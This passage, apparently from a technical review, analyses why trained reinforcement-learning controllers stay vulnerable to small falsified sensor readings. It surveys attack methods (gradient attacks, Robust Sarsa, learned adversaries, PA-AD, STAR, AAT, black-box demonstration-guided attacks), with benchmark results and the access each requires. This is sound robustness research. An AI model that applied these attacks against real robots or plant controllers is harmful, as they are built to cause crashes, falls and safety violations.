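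Volume is also a poor measure of exposure, because a controller does not visit all states equally often. Suppose the reactor's adjustable cooling were replaced with a switch that either raises or lowers the temperature by half a degree per step. By symmetry, the two actions would be equally good exactly at the target, so the state that the controller is meant to maintain would be a tie. If the controller cools whenever the reactor is too hot and heats whenever it is too cold, then from almost any recoverable starting point the temperature soon falls into a pattern in which every second step is within 0.1 degrees of the target. The reactor then spends half its time in a band that covers only 4% of the range from which it can recover.

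The argument fails altogether with the original, continuously adjustable cooling. The best action, $-0.794x$, is different for every temperature, so any false reading changes it and $B^*(s)$ contains only the true state. Li and colleagues restrict their theory to a finite set of actions, although they also apply the method derived from it to simulated robots with continuous actions.

The argument is strongest for images, because changing a few pixels in Pong does not move the ball, and the altered picture still shows the same situation. A thermometer reading has no such redundancy. If it is half a degree too low, it is also a valid reading of a different state, where the best action may well be different.

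Even so, an attacker who changes the action does not necessarily do much damage. Near a tie the competing actions are almost equally good. Suppose the Q* value of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. Going from the true state to the displayed one then changes each value by at most $L\epsilon$, so the action that is best in the displayed state is at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best one in the true state. Over a discounted future the total loss is at most

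$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Small perturbations can therefore cause an exactly optimal policy to lose a lot only if Q* is steep or has jumps, or if small losses add up over a long time. Q* is often steep near danger. For example, a car approaching an obstacle may be able to pass equally well on either side, but an attacker who repeatedly makes it switch sides can leave it too little room to pass on either.

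Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that even an accurate Q* is open to attack, since the attacker can display a state whose best action is a poor one in the true state. They use a grid world to show how badly an exactly optimal policy can perform. The agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid and loses 1 per step. It gains 10 for reaching a cell with gold and loses 10 for reaching a bomb. The attacker can display any cell next to the true one.

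An attacker can keep even an exactly optimal policy from reaching the gold, which lies at the edge of the grid. From a cell diagonal to the gold, moving toward the edge and moving sideways are equally good. Suppose the policy moves toward the edge. When the agent is next to the gold along the edge, the attacker shows it the diagonal cell as its position, so the agent moves into the wall and stays where it is. The attacker can repeat this until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. If the policy breaks the tie the other way, the attacker can make the agent move back and forth between two cells near the gold.

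The experiments support this. Over 500 training runs, tables learned by ordinary Q-learning scored an average of 7.35 without an attacker. The average fell to −612 against attackers trained to beat this kind of policy, and to −969 when Venkatesh and colleagues counted only the most damaging attacker in each run. They acknowledge that a one-cell budget is large for such a small map.

They also built a continuous version that is five units wide. Each action moves the agent half a unit, and the attacker can shift each coordinate of the reading by a quarter of a unit. The average return over ten runs was 4.1 without an attacker and 4.3 with random errors of up to the same size. A standard gradient-based attack changed the action in 28% of the states the agent visited, but the return remained at 4.1. When the attacker instead chose readings based on how much damage the resulting action would do,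 the return fell to −20.8. These agents used neural networks, so part of that drop may come from errors in the learned Q-function.

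## What flaws remain in a policy after training has converged?

Once training has converged, a controller's neural network is usually close to the optimal action-value function, Q*, but still contains errors. Training reduces the average error over the states that the controller visits, while an attacker looks for the worst error that a perturbation can exploit. A policy with a very small average error can therefore still be easy to attack.

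### Average error and worst-case error

The average is explicit in a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs a Q-value for every possible action. The controller takes the action with the highest value. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN training takes recorded steps and adjusts the network to shrink the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of this equation:

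$$\text{average of}\ \ \big|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big|$$

A state that comes up once in a thousand steps has only a thousandth of the weight in this average, so a large error there changes the average little.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and action A is better than action B by 1 in every state. An optimal policy would always choose A, so no false reading could hurt it. The learned Q-function is exact except in fifty strips, each 0.0001 wide, centered at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. In these strips it undervalues A by 2, so the policy chooses B.

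The strips cover 0.5% of the states. If all states are equally likely, the policy loses an average of 0.005 per step. But the strips are 0.02 apart, so every state lies within about 0.01 of one. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can show the policy a strip state at every step, and the policy then loses 1 per step, 200 times as much. Random errors of up to the same size do almost no harm, because a randomly shifted reading falls in a strip 0.5% of the time, as often as an unshifted one.

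Whether this Q-function counts as close to Q* depends on how the errors in different states are combined. The usual choice is an $L^p$ norm:

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_p=\Big(\int\sum_a |Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|^p\,ds\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $p=1$ gives the average error and $p=2$ gives the root mean square. Larger values of $p$ give large errors more weight, and in the limit the norm becomes the maximum norm, $L^\infty$, which is the largest error. An error of 2 across a total width $W$ has an $L^p$ norm of $2W^{1/p}$.

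| | Strips 0.0001 wide | Strips 0.000001 wide |
|---|---|---|
| States where the policy is wrong | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| States with an error within 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| $L^1$ distance from Q* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| $L^2$ distance | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| $L^{10}$ distance | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| $L^\infty$ distance | 2 | 2 |

Narrowing the strips makes the distance arbitrarily small for any finite $p$, but the attack works just as well. Only the maximum norm still shows the error.

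### The theorem on finite norms

Li and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a problem they constructed. The state is a position between −1 and 1, and the controller can step left or right. A step to the right earns $k$ times the position, and a step to the left earns $-k$ times the position. The best policy therefore always moves away from the center.

For any finite $p$, any attack budget $\epsilon$ and any distance $\delta$, however small, Li and colleagues modify Q* in strips spaced evenly over the whole range of states, less than $\epsilon$ apart. In each strip, they lower the value of the better action by more than the entire range of Q*, so that the worse action ranks first. They make the strips narrow enough to keep the $L^p$ distance from Q* to about $\delta$ or less. The resulting policy is wrong on a tiny set of states, but almost every state has a neighbor within $\epsilon$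 that would make the policy choose the wrong action if observed instead.

The second half of the theorem concerns the maximum norm. If no Q-value is off by more than $\delta$, the difference between two Q-values is off by at most $2\delta$. At position $s$, the better action's Q-value is higher by more than $2k|s|$, so the policy can be wrong only within $\delta/k$ of the center. An attacker can make it choose the worse action only in a band around the center with a width of at most $2\epsilon+2\delta/k$. The $2\epsilon$ would remain even with the exact Q*, because the best action changes at the center, but the $2\delta/k$ goes to zero as $\delta$ does.

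This proves that a small average error does not guarantee robustness, but it does not show that trained networks have such strips. Li and colleagues go further in their commentary, writing that with a small finite-norm error "there always exist adversarial examples near almost all states". But the proof constructs one vulnerable Q-function for each error level, and many harmless ones have the same error. In the example with fifty strips, undervaluing action A by 0.01 everywhere gives the same $L^1$ distance and never changes the policy's choice.

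### What DQN and PPO minimize

Since Q* is unknown, DQN minimizes the Bellman error instead of the distance from Q*. In the maximum norm, a small Bellman error does imply a small distance. If the Bellman error is at most $\beta$ everywhere, the same argument that limits how far falsified costs can shift the Q-values gives

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

A small average Bellman error does not guarantee that a Q-function is close to Q* everywhere. Li and colleagues construct a second problem in which they add a narrow bump to Q* for one action. The resulting function violates the Bellman equation only at the bump and in two equally narrow intervals from which one step leads into it. Narrowing the bump without lowering it therefore brings the average Bellman error toward zero. They prove the same for a loss that weights each state by how often the controller visits it, as DQN's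 does.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used method that adjusts action probabilities directly. Li and colleagues (2025) rewrite a PPO update as an attempt to match an improved policy by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the visited states. They again construct a problem in which a policy can be arbitrarily close on average to one that always ranks the best action first, yet almost every state still has a misleading neighbor. A small maximum divergence across states rules this out, except near states where the better policy has almost no preference between actions.

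Li and colleagues also trained DQN agents on four Atari games with different versions of the Bellman error. The attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. Each cell in the table gives the clean return, then the return under a gradient-based attack.

| Game | Average error ($p=1$) | Root mean square ($p=2$) | Approximate maximum | Average of nearby maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 20.6 → 20.7 |
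| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 21.8 → 21.7 | 33.3 → 33.2 | 31.5 → 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 → 27 | 1,315 → 19 | 1,356 → 1,357 | 1,326 → 1,316 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 → 0 | 30,620 → 0 | 49,500 → 48,230 | 40,890 → 36,760 |

The first three columns mostly fit the theory. The exception is Freeway with $p=2$, where the attack had almost no effect, although the clean return was already a third lower.

Most of the benefit seems to come from searching nearby readings, which amounts to training against the attack. Nobody can compute the maximum over all states, so the approximation finds the largest error among the readings within the attacker's reach of each recorded state, then gives more weight to the recorded states where this error is large. The agents in the last column had the search but not the extra weight, and they were nearly as robust in three of the four games. This fits the example with fifty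 strips, where every state has an error of 2 within reach, so the average of the nearby maxima is 2 however narrow the strips are.

### Rarely visited states

A loss that weights states by how often the policy visits them does little to correct the network's errors in rare states. Li and colleagues show that even a maximum norm has this problem when it includes the weights. Their guarantee requires every state and action to occur with some minimum frequency. If the rarest states occur a million times less often than a typical state, an error in them can be a million times larger and still produce the same weighted error.

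They argue that DQN meets the requirement because it sometimes takes random actions during training, so every combination of state and action has a positive probability. But that probability can be extremely small. Their DQN agents end up taking a random action in 1% of steps, so the chance that the next ten actions are all random is $10^{-20}$. States that the controller reaches only through a long series of mistakes will hardly ever come up late in training, when the policy is already good.

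An attacker may not need to bring the plant into a rare state, because a false reading can make it appear to be in one. In a cooling system, for instance, an open valve normally goes with cold pipes. By altering one sensor, an attacker can show the policy an open valve and warm pipes, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Li and colleagues prove that a loss weighted by how often each state is visited allows large errors in rare states. These errors may explain much of the damage in practice, but this is still a conjecture because their experiments do not record how unusual the false readings were.

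### Sharp changes of action

In the strip example, the value of action A drops by 2 and recovers within a width of 0.0001, which requires a slope of at least 40,000. A smoother Q-function could not contain such strips. With one state variable, an error that peaks at $h$ away from the ends of the interval and has a slope of at most $M$ adds at least $h^2/M$ to the average error. If the average error is 0.01 and the slope is at most 10, the peak cannot exceed about 0.32, which is too small to change the policy's choice.

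Smoothness limits the largest error much less when there are many variables, because a tall peak in the error can then occupy very little volume. With 21 variables, as in the hotel cooling controller, the same average error and slope limit would allow a peak of about 4.3.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study the smoothness of the policy itself. Let $\alpha$ be the most that any permitted false reading can change the policy's action probabilities, measured as the total probability that moves from some actions to others. They prove that

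$$\|V^\pi-\tilde V\|_\infty\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big(R+\gamma\|V^\pi\|_\infty\big)$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's value with true readings, $\tilde V$ its value under attack, and $R$ the largest possible size of a reward. A false reading affects the immediate reward by at most $2\alpha R$ and the discounted value of what follows by at most $2\alpha\gamma\|V^\pi\|_\infty$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up these losses over time. If the action probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then $\alpha\le L\epsilon$, so a smooth policy can lose only a little to small perturbations.

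The bound is correct but often too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's value can be as high as 100, and the bound is $20{,}000\alpha$. No policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than one percentage point.

It is also uninformative for most deterministic policies. Because such a policy picks a single action for each reading, $\alpha$ is 1 whenever a false reading changes that action, even slightly. This is true of the reactor's optimal policy, $u=-0.794x$, although it is a smooth function.

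Russo and Proutiere report that policies trained with DDPG, a method that outputs a single continuous action, withstood attacks better in their experiments, and they attribute this to smoothness. That explanation is a conjecture, because the bound does not cover such policies and DDPG differs from the other methods in more than smoothness. A sharp change of action is also not always a flaw, because a controller that can only heat or cool has to switch abruptly somewhere.

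### Sensitive directions that policies share

Fifty errors were enough to endanger every state when there was one variable. With 21 variables, the same spacing would require $50^{21}$ errors, far too many for a network to hold independently. If real policies are vulnerable almost everywhere, their errors probably follow some pattern.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) looked for such a pattern in policies for Atari games. She calls a direction highly sensitive if shifting every observation slightly in that direction greatly reduces the return, while a random shift of the same size does not.

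Suppose a linear policy scores each action by a weighted sum of the pixels and chooses the action with the highest score. A change proportional to the weights of action $b$ raises that action's score through every pixel, whereas in a random change most of the effects cancel. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, this change typically shifts the score about 84 times as much as a random change of equal size. The same change favors $b$ in every state, because the weights do not depend on the state. Korkmaz proves that a linear policy is highly sensitive to changes in this direction if $b$ is a bad choice in many of the states that earn reward and the weights and scores meet some further conditions.

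The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Korkmaz computed a direction from one randomly chosen game frame, then added it to every frame of a different episode. She also added directions computed from one game to the frames of another. The table shows how much performance the policies lost. A loss of 100% means a policy did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action in every state.

| Game attacked | Random direction | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
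|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 8% | 76% | 50% |
| RoadRunner | 3% | 96% | 82% |
| JamesBond | 4% | 61% | 91% |
| CrazyClimber | 5% | 98% | 99% |
| TimePilot | 3% | 52% | 31% |
| Pong | 5% | 100% | 95% |

In JamesBond, a single fixed direction did far more damage than a new one computed for every frame (61% versus 10%). The fixed direction kept pushing the policy toward the same action, so the character could not jump far enough to clear obstacles.

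How widely policies share these directions depends on the method used to find them. The table uses a method that favors changes to few pixels. With another standard method, directions from a different game reduce performance by less than 4% in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, no more than random noise does.

Directions from ordinary policies also worked against policies that Korkmaz had trained with the robust method of Zhang and colleagues. These robust policies lost 40% in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong. Korkmaz limited the overall size of each change but not the change to any one pixel, so these attacks may have gone beyond what the robust policies were trained to withstand.

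Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to "non-robust features", patterns in the games that help a policy choose well but that tiny changes can alter. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the directions as revealing an approximately linear structure in what policies learn. Both are interpretations, and because all the policies came from the DQN family, similarities between their networks could also explain part of the effect.

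Some changes to a policy's input do great damage even when they aren't computed from the policy. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) blurred game images, rotated them by a few degrees or shifted them by one or two pixels, with settings chosen separately for each game. Shifting the images reduced performance by 62% to 100% in five games, at least as much as a computed attack did in each. An attacker may therefore not need to know the policy to find a damaging change. The results don't show that such flaws lie within a small per-pixel budget, because a shifted image can differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel.

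### Would more or different training remove the flaws?

More training removes the errors it encounters. In the strip example, a million further steps would include about 5,000 in the strips, or 100 in each, which would probably be enough to correct them. With 21 variables, errors of the same width and spacing would occupy less than $10^{-48}$ of the state space's volume, and training would never come across one by chance. The clean return would not reveal them either. After six million training steps, the standard Pong agent that Li and colleagues tested had a perfect score of 21, but it scored −21 under attack.

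A larger network can approximate Q* more closely on average, but it can also represent narrower errors, and the theorem holds however small the average error becomes. The PPO experiments of Li and colleagues cannot show whether size helps in practice, because all their agents used the same simple type of network. They also don't show how training produces vulnerable policies when harmless errors of the same average size are possible.

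Another idea is to add random noise to the readings during training. Li and colleagues measured how ordinary PPO agents cope with random noise in four simulated locomotion tasks, though they did not train agents with it. The noise reduced the return by at most 12%, while the most damaging attack with the same budget reduced it by at least 93%. In the Ant task, the return fell from 5,381 to 5,329 with random noise and to −3,107 under that attack. Since these agents already handled random noise well, training on it would probably have corrected little.

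Engineers can also vary properties of the simulated plant, such as its masses and friction, so that the policy encounters a wider range of states. This should reduce errors from rarely visited states. But training would still minimize an average, so narrow errors could remain between the states it samples.

Training against one kind of perturbation can make a policy more vulnerable to others. In 2023, Korkmaz found that policies trained to resist computed attacks did worse than ordinary ones under several of the simple image changes she tested.

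## How is the most damaging false reading found, and what must the attacker know?

The simplest attacks on a frozen policy look for a false reading that changes its action. Stronger attacks also estimate how much harm the new action will do. The strongest attacks plan a sequence of false readings, because a mistake that does little harm now can put the plant in a state where the next mistake is disastrous.

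### Attacks that follow the gradient

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and four co-authors applied a technique for fooling image classifiers to policies that play Atari games. The technique, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), relies on the gradient, which gives the effect of a small increase in each component of the reading on some chosen quantity. Here the quantity is a loss $J$ that rises as the policy's preferred action becomes less likely. The false reading is

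$$\hat s = s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big)$$

so every component moves by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises $J$. Suppose a reading has three components and $J$ changes by 2, −0.5 and 0.1 per unit increase in them. The attacker raises the first and third by $\epsilon$ and lowers the second, and $J$ goes up by about $2.6\epsilon$. In a game image, such small effects add up over thousands of pixels.

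FGSM treats the policy as linear near the true reading. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is more accurate because it takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the reading outside the budget, PGD moves it back within the budget.

Russo and Proutiere describe gradient attacks as a first-order approximation of the best attack, because gradient attacks don't account for what happens over the rest of the run. In Venkatesh and colleagues' continuous grid world, for instance, a gradient attack changed more than a quarter of the actions without lowering the return.

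### Changing the action as much as possible

Robots usually have continuous actions, such as joint torques. For these, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack in 2020. It looks for the permitted reading whose action is farthest from the one the policy would take on the true reading. A PPO policy for a robot typically outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and a random spread around it with covariance $\Sigma$, so the attacker maximizes

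$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to parts of the action that the policy normally varies little. The difference and its gradient are both zero at the true reading, so the search needs random noise to start.

MAD requires the policy's parameters but no knowledge of the plant or the rewards, so it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The reactor's optimal policy, $u=-0.794x$, changes its action by the same amount whether the reading is one degree too low or too high. An attacker who alternates between the two keeps the temperature within about 0.56 degrees of the target, while one who always chooses the low reading pushes it 1.34 degrees above.

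### Estimating what each action costs

A Q-function tells the attacker how harmful an action is. With the Q-function of the policy under attack, the attacker can look for the reading that triggers the worst action in the true state:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The false reading should be an input only to the policy, not to the value estimate, because the plant is still in state $s$. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) used the false reading in both, and that correcting this made the attack more successful. PPO learns only the value $V(s)$ of each state, not of each action. Minimizing $V(\hat s)$ therefore finds a reading that resembles a bad situation, but the policy's response to that reading may be harmless.

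In their Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker therefore learns a new Q-function by observing the frozen policy in operation. Sarsa is a standard algorithm that moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the policy takes next. The attacker's network can have narrow errors of its own, which would send the search in a wrong direction. Training therefore minimizes

$$\sum\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]^2+\lambda\sum\max_{\hat a\,\text{near}\,a}\big[Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\big]^2$$

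The second term penalizes Q-values that change sharply when the action changes slightly, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Zhang and colleagues compared these attacks on PPO policies for simulated walking robots. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a full body. The table shows the average return over 50 episodes.

| Attack (2020) | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
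| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic attack, using state values | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

With the same budget, some methods did much more damage than others. On Hopper, random noise removed 8% of the return, MAD about half and Robust Sarsa three quarters. On Walker2d, the first three attacks removed about 3% at most, so someone who tested the policy with only those might have called it robust, but Robust Sarsa removed 80%.

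### The attacker's own decision problem

Robust Sarsa learns its Q-function from runs without an attacker, so it values each action as if all later readings will be true. It can therefore miss the most damaging attack. Suppose a robot walks along a path beside a drop and earns 1 per step, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A false reading can make it pause for one step, which earns 0.8, or move to the edge, which still earns 1. From the edge, the robot normally steps back onto the path and earns another 1. But a second false reading can make it step off the edge, after which it earns nothing.

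| Action on the path | Value if later readings are true | Value if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 10 | 1.9 |
| Pause | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| Move to the edge | 10 | 1 |

An attacker guided by the first column of values makes the robot pause at every step, but the robot still collects 8. A far-sighted attacker reduces that to 1 with only two false readings, one to bring the robot to the edge and one to make it step off.

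The attacker can plan like this because the policy is frozen. The policy always responds to a given reading in the same way, or with the same probabilities, so from the attacker's side it is just another part of the plant. This is why, as Russo and Proutiere and Zhang and colleagues both show, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, with false readings as actions and the controller's losses as rewards. Its state is the true state, and its transition probabilities combine the policy with the plant:

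$$\bar p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The lowest value to which an attacker can reduce the policy satisfies the Bellman equation

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

To solve it, the attacker starts from any guess for $\tilde V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. In the example, the path and the edge both start at their unattacked value of 10. The first round lowers the path's value to 9.8 and the edge's to 0, because the attacker can make the robot step off the edge. The second round lowers the path's value to 1, which gives the solution.

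The attacker can have goals other than a low return. Russo and Proutiere suggest rewarding the attacker for reaching particular states, causing oscillations, or making the controller waste energy. Each reward defines a different MDP with its own best attack.

An attacker who knows the policy, the plant and the rewards can solve the MDP directly if it is small enough. Otherwise the attacker can use reinforcement learning, but there may be as many false readings to choose from as states. Russo and Proutiere reduce this difficulty for attackers who want to minimize the return. If the policy is deterministic, a false reading's harm depends only on the action it triggers, so an attacker who sees the controller's actions can learn one value per action instead of one per reading. For Pong, they also replaced the image with the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Their learned attacks did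 more damage than gradient attacks in Pong and in several simple control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart.

### Learned adversaries

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied this idea to more complex simulated robots. They trained a second neural network, the adversary, to output a perturbation for each true state, and cut off any part that exceeded the budget. They used PPO to train both the adversary and the policies under attack. Training the adversary did not require the policy's gradients, but it did require running the policy repeatedly in its environment and receiving the rewards.

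| Attack (2021) | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

Robust Sarsa brought Ant and HalfCheetah almost to a standstill, while the learned adversary made them run backward. The learned adversary's advantage over Robust Sarsa was smaller on Hopper and Walker2d. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network trained by trial and error may not find the best attack. For both attacks, the table gives the lowest return over several training settings.

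Learning an adversary this way is much harder when the policy works from images, because the adversary has to produce a whole image at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the job between two components. The "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to shift the policy's action probabilities, for example toward moving left. The "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find the permitted image that shifts the probabilities furthest in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses at most 18 numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

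Sun and colleagues prove that this division does not rule out the strongest attack. If shifting some probability toward worse actions lowers the policy's value, shifting more lowers it further. Once the attacker has chosen a direction, it should therefore push as far as the budget allows. The proof is for a finite MDP, and in practice the actor's gradient search may stop short of the furthest shift. Sun and colleagues report that their method, PA-AD, did more damage than earlier attacks in various Atari games and on simulated robots. Unlike the learned adversary, PA-AD needs the policy's parameters.

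### Choosing the moment and the sensor

In the path example, two false readings did more damage than a false reading at every step. Behzadan and Munir report a similar result from Lin's Atari experiments, where altering a quarter of the frames was enough if the attacker chose the right ones.

An attacker can also learn when to perturb the reading. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), Behzadan and Hsu use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses at each step between leaving the reading alone and perturbing it to trigger the action with the lowest Q-value.

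Other attacks concentrate on particular sensors. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards. The robot still reached its goal when the perturbation was spread evenly over all its readings, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when the same budget was concentrated on the readings for what lay ahead.

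The STAR attack uses the policy's gradient to choose the direction of each change and learns which readings matter most in each state. With the published settings, it changes those readings three times as much as the others. The tests used two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal.

| | Aliengo | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reward from random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| From the best gradient attack | 28.4% | 38.2% |
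| From STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

ANYmal normally fell about once in 4,000 control steps, or 40 seconds of walking, but under STAR it fell about once in 134 steps. The experiment compared STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks, so it does not show whether STAR does more damage than Robust Sarsa or a learned adversary.

The mathematical argument for STAR is also weaker than it appears, so the evidence for the method is its experimental results. The paper derives one condition that a successful attack must meet and another that guarantees success. Both depend on the change in each action's probability, summed over all actions. That sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 with or without the attack. The first condition therefore always holds, and the second never holds for an attack that changes the action probabilities.

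The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) of He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, also takes the past into account. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reads the recent states, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation. It learns from recorded attacks. For each recorded perturbation, two further networks estimate its advantage $A$, meaning how much more damage it did than would be expected in that situation. AAT uses

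$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}$$

which always lies between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, so a single badly overestimated value cannot dominate. During an attack, the transformer generates perturbations for which it expects a high advantage. It needs only one pass through the network per step, whereas PGD runs a new search each time.

The table shows the average score of a PPO policy in the Atari game Breakout. In the last column, the attackers had no access to this policy and prepared their attacks on a substitute.

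| Attack | With access to the policy | Through a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 427 | 427 |
| FGSM | 41 | 130 |
| Skip (timed) | 38 | 95 |
| Strategically timed attack | 44 | 69 |
| EDGE (timed) | 50 | 61 |
| PA-AD | 66 | 100 |
| AAT | 7 | 20 |

The three timed attacks did about as much damage as FGSM when the attacker had access to the policy, and more than FGSM when the attacker used a substitute. Timing is not necessarily the reason for the greater damage, because the attacks may also differ in how they compute each perturbation.

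He et al. attribute AAT's success to the link between successive perturbations. But if the policy reacts only to the current reading and the attacker sees the full state, the Bellman equation shows that the best attack needs no memory of earlier steps. PA-AD could in principle have done at least as well under the same budget. Its score of 66 suggests that its training did not come close to finding the best attack in this test. AAT's lead may therefore reflect better training rather than a need for memory.

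### What access each attack needs

All these attackers must be able to read the true observation and replace it before the policy acts. They differ in what else they need beforehand.

| Attack | Policy's parameters | Practice runs with the policy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, maximal action difference | Yes | No | None |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | Yes | Rewards |
| PA-AD | Yes | Yes | Rewards |
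| Learned adversary (2021) | No | Yes, many | Rewards |
| Transfer from a substitute | No | Sometimes | A similar policy of the attacker's own |
| Demonstration-guided attack (2026) | No | No | Recordings of safe runs and a copy of the task |

Keeping the parameters secret rules out the methods in the first three rows, but not the learned adversary, which is stronger than Robust Sarsa in the 2021 results. The learned adversary mainly needs practice against the policy. Someone who can buy the same robot, or run the same policy in a simulator, can train the adversary on that copy and use it elsewhere. Practicing on a refinery's controller without anyone noticing is much harder.

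The attacker can avoid this by training a substitute policy for the same task and computing perturbations that mislead it. These often mislead the real policy too, though with less effect, which is consistent with the shared sensitive directions that Korkmaz reports. In Breakout, the PPO policy scored 41 points under FGSM when the attacker had the policy itself and 130 when the attacker had only a substitute. He et al. suggest that the substitute's perturbations are less effective because they fit the substitute too closely.

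Behzadan and Hsu train the substitute on recordings of the target policy so that it resembles the original. The attacker then uses the substitute's Q-function to decide which action would be worst.

### Attacks learned from recordings alone

Fan, Jiang and colleagues go further in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Their attacker tries to cause safety violations without practicing on the controller or being told what counts as a violation. For each controller, the attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe operation and a copy of the task environment that supplies the task reward.

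The attacker trains three models on this material. The first gives each observation a danger score, learning to output −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for those the attacker's practice policy produces. The second is the practice policy, which learns to earn the task reward while avoiding observations with high danger scores. It later serves as the substitute. The third predicts the next observation from the current one and the action.

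During the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that leads to the most dangerous predicted observation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t,\ \pi_{\text{sub}}(o_t+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the danger score, $f$ the prediction model and $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ the substitute policy. As in the corrected critic attack, the false reading goes only into the policy, while the prediction starts from the true observation. The attacker takes 25 gradient steps through these models and sends the resulting false reading to the real controller. The attacker optimizes only one step ahead, so this method does not solve the attacker's MDP.

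Fan and colleagues tested the attack on the car and drone tasks that Liu and colleagues had used, and in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The safety cost is the number of steps with a violation, which in MetaDrive means speeding. Car and drone episodes last at most 300 steps.

| Task | Largest budget | Safety cost without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Circle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 125 |
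| Car, Run | 0.20 | 0.1 | 257 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Drone, Run | 0.20 | 0 | 256 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 12 |

In 12 of 15 conditions (three budgets per task), the attack caused more violations than every baseline with the same access, but those baselines were only random perturbations, which are not very hard to beat. The stronger evidence is that in 7 of those 12, the attack also did more damage than two attacks that use the controller's own reward and cost estimates. It did so at all three budgets in MetaDrive.

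Random noise did more damage than the attack in the other three conditions, all Run tasks with small budgets. For the drone with a budget of 0.10, the attack raised the safety cost to 66, while random noise raised it to 129 in a smaller test.

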